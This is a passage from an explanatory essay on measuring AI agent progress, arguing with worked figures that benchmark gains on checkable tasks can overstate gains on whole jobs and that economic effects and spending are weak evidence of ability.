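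There is less evidence that the gap is growing than that it exists. Measuring growth would require giving older and newer models the same open-ended tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues have only begun to do. Paper rejection is also a crude measure, since a model could improve a lot and still have its paper rejected by a top conference. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models score far better on such work than models would have a year ago.

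If the gap is growing, the gains on checkable tasks are still real, but they predict less about other work. Suppose 60% of a job consists of checkable tasks and 40% of open-ended ones. If an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on the first kind and from 5% to 10% on the second, its rate over the whole job rises from 26% to 52%. A benchmark of checkable tasks would show a 40-point gain, which is accurate for those tasks but overstates the gain on the whole job by 14 points. The overall gain could be much smaller still in a project that starts with the open-ended part, such as choosing what to investigate.

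### Ability and economic effect

*Agents' Last Exam* notes that strong benchmark results have not led to economically meaningful use in many professions, and attributes this largely to benchmarks that don't measure valuable work over long periods. Critics sometimes argue instead that agents can't have improved much because their economic effects are small.

Kapoor and colleagues give a different explanation. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects. On this view, AI's abilities could improve greatly while its economic effect stays small. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

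One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, an agent that halves discovery time shortens the whole process by only a sixth. The improvement would be real, but someone counting only new medicines would barely notice it for a decade.

Heavy use is equally weak evidence of ability. According to Udinmwen, some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, so they or their employers must expect the work to be worth the price. Its actual value depends on how much of the agents' output they can use, which neither the bill nor a benchmark score measures.
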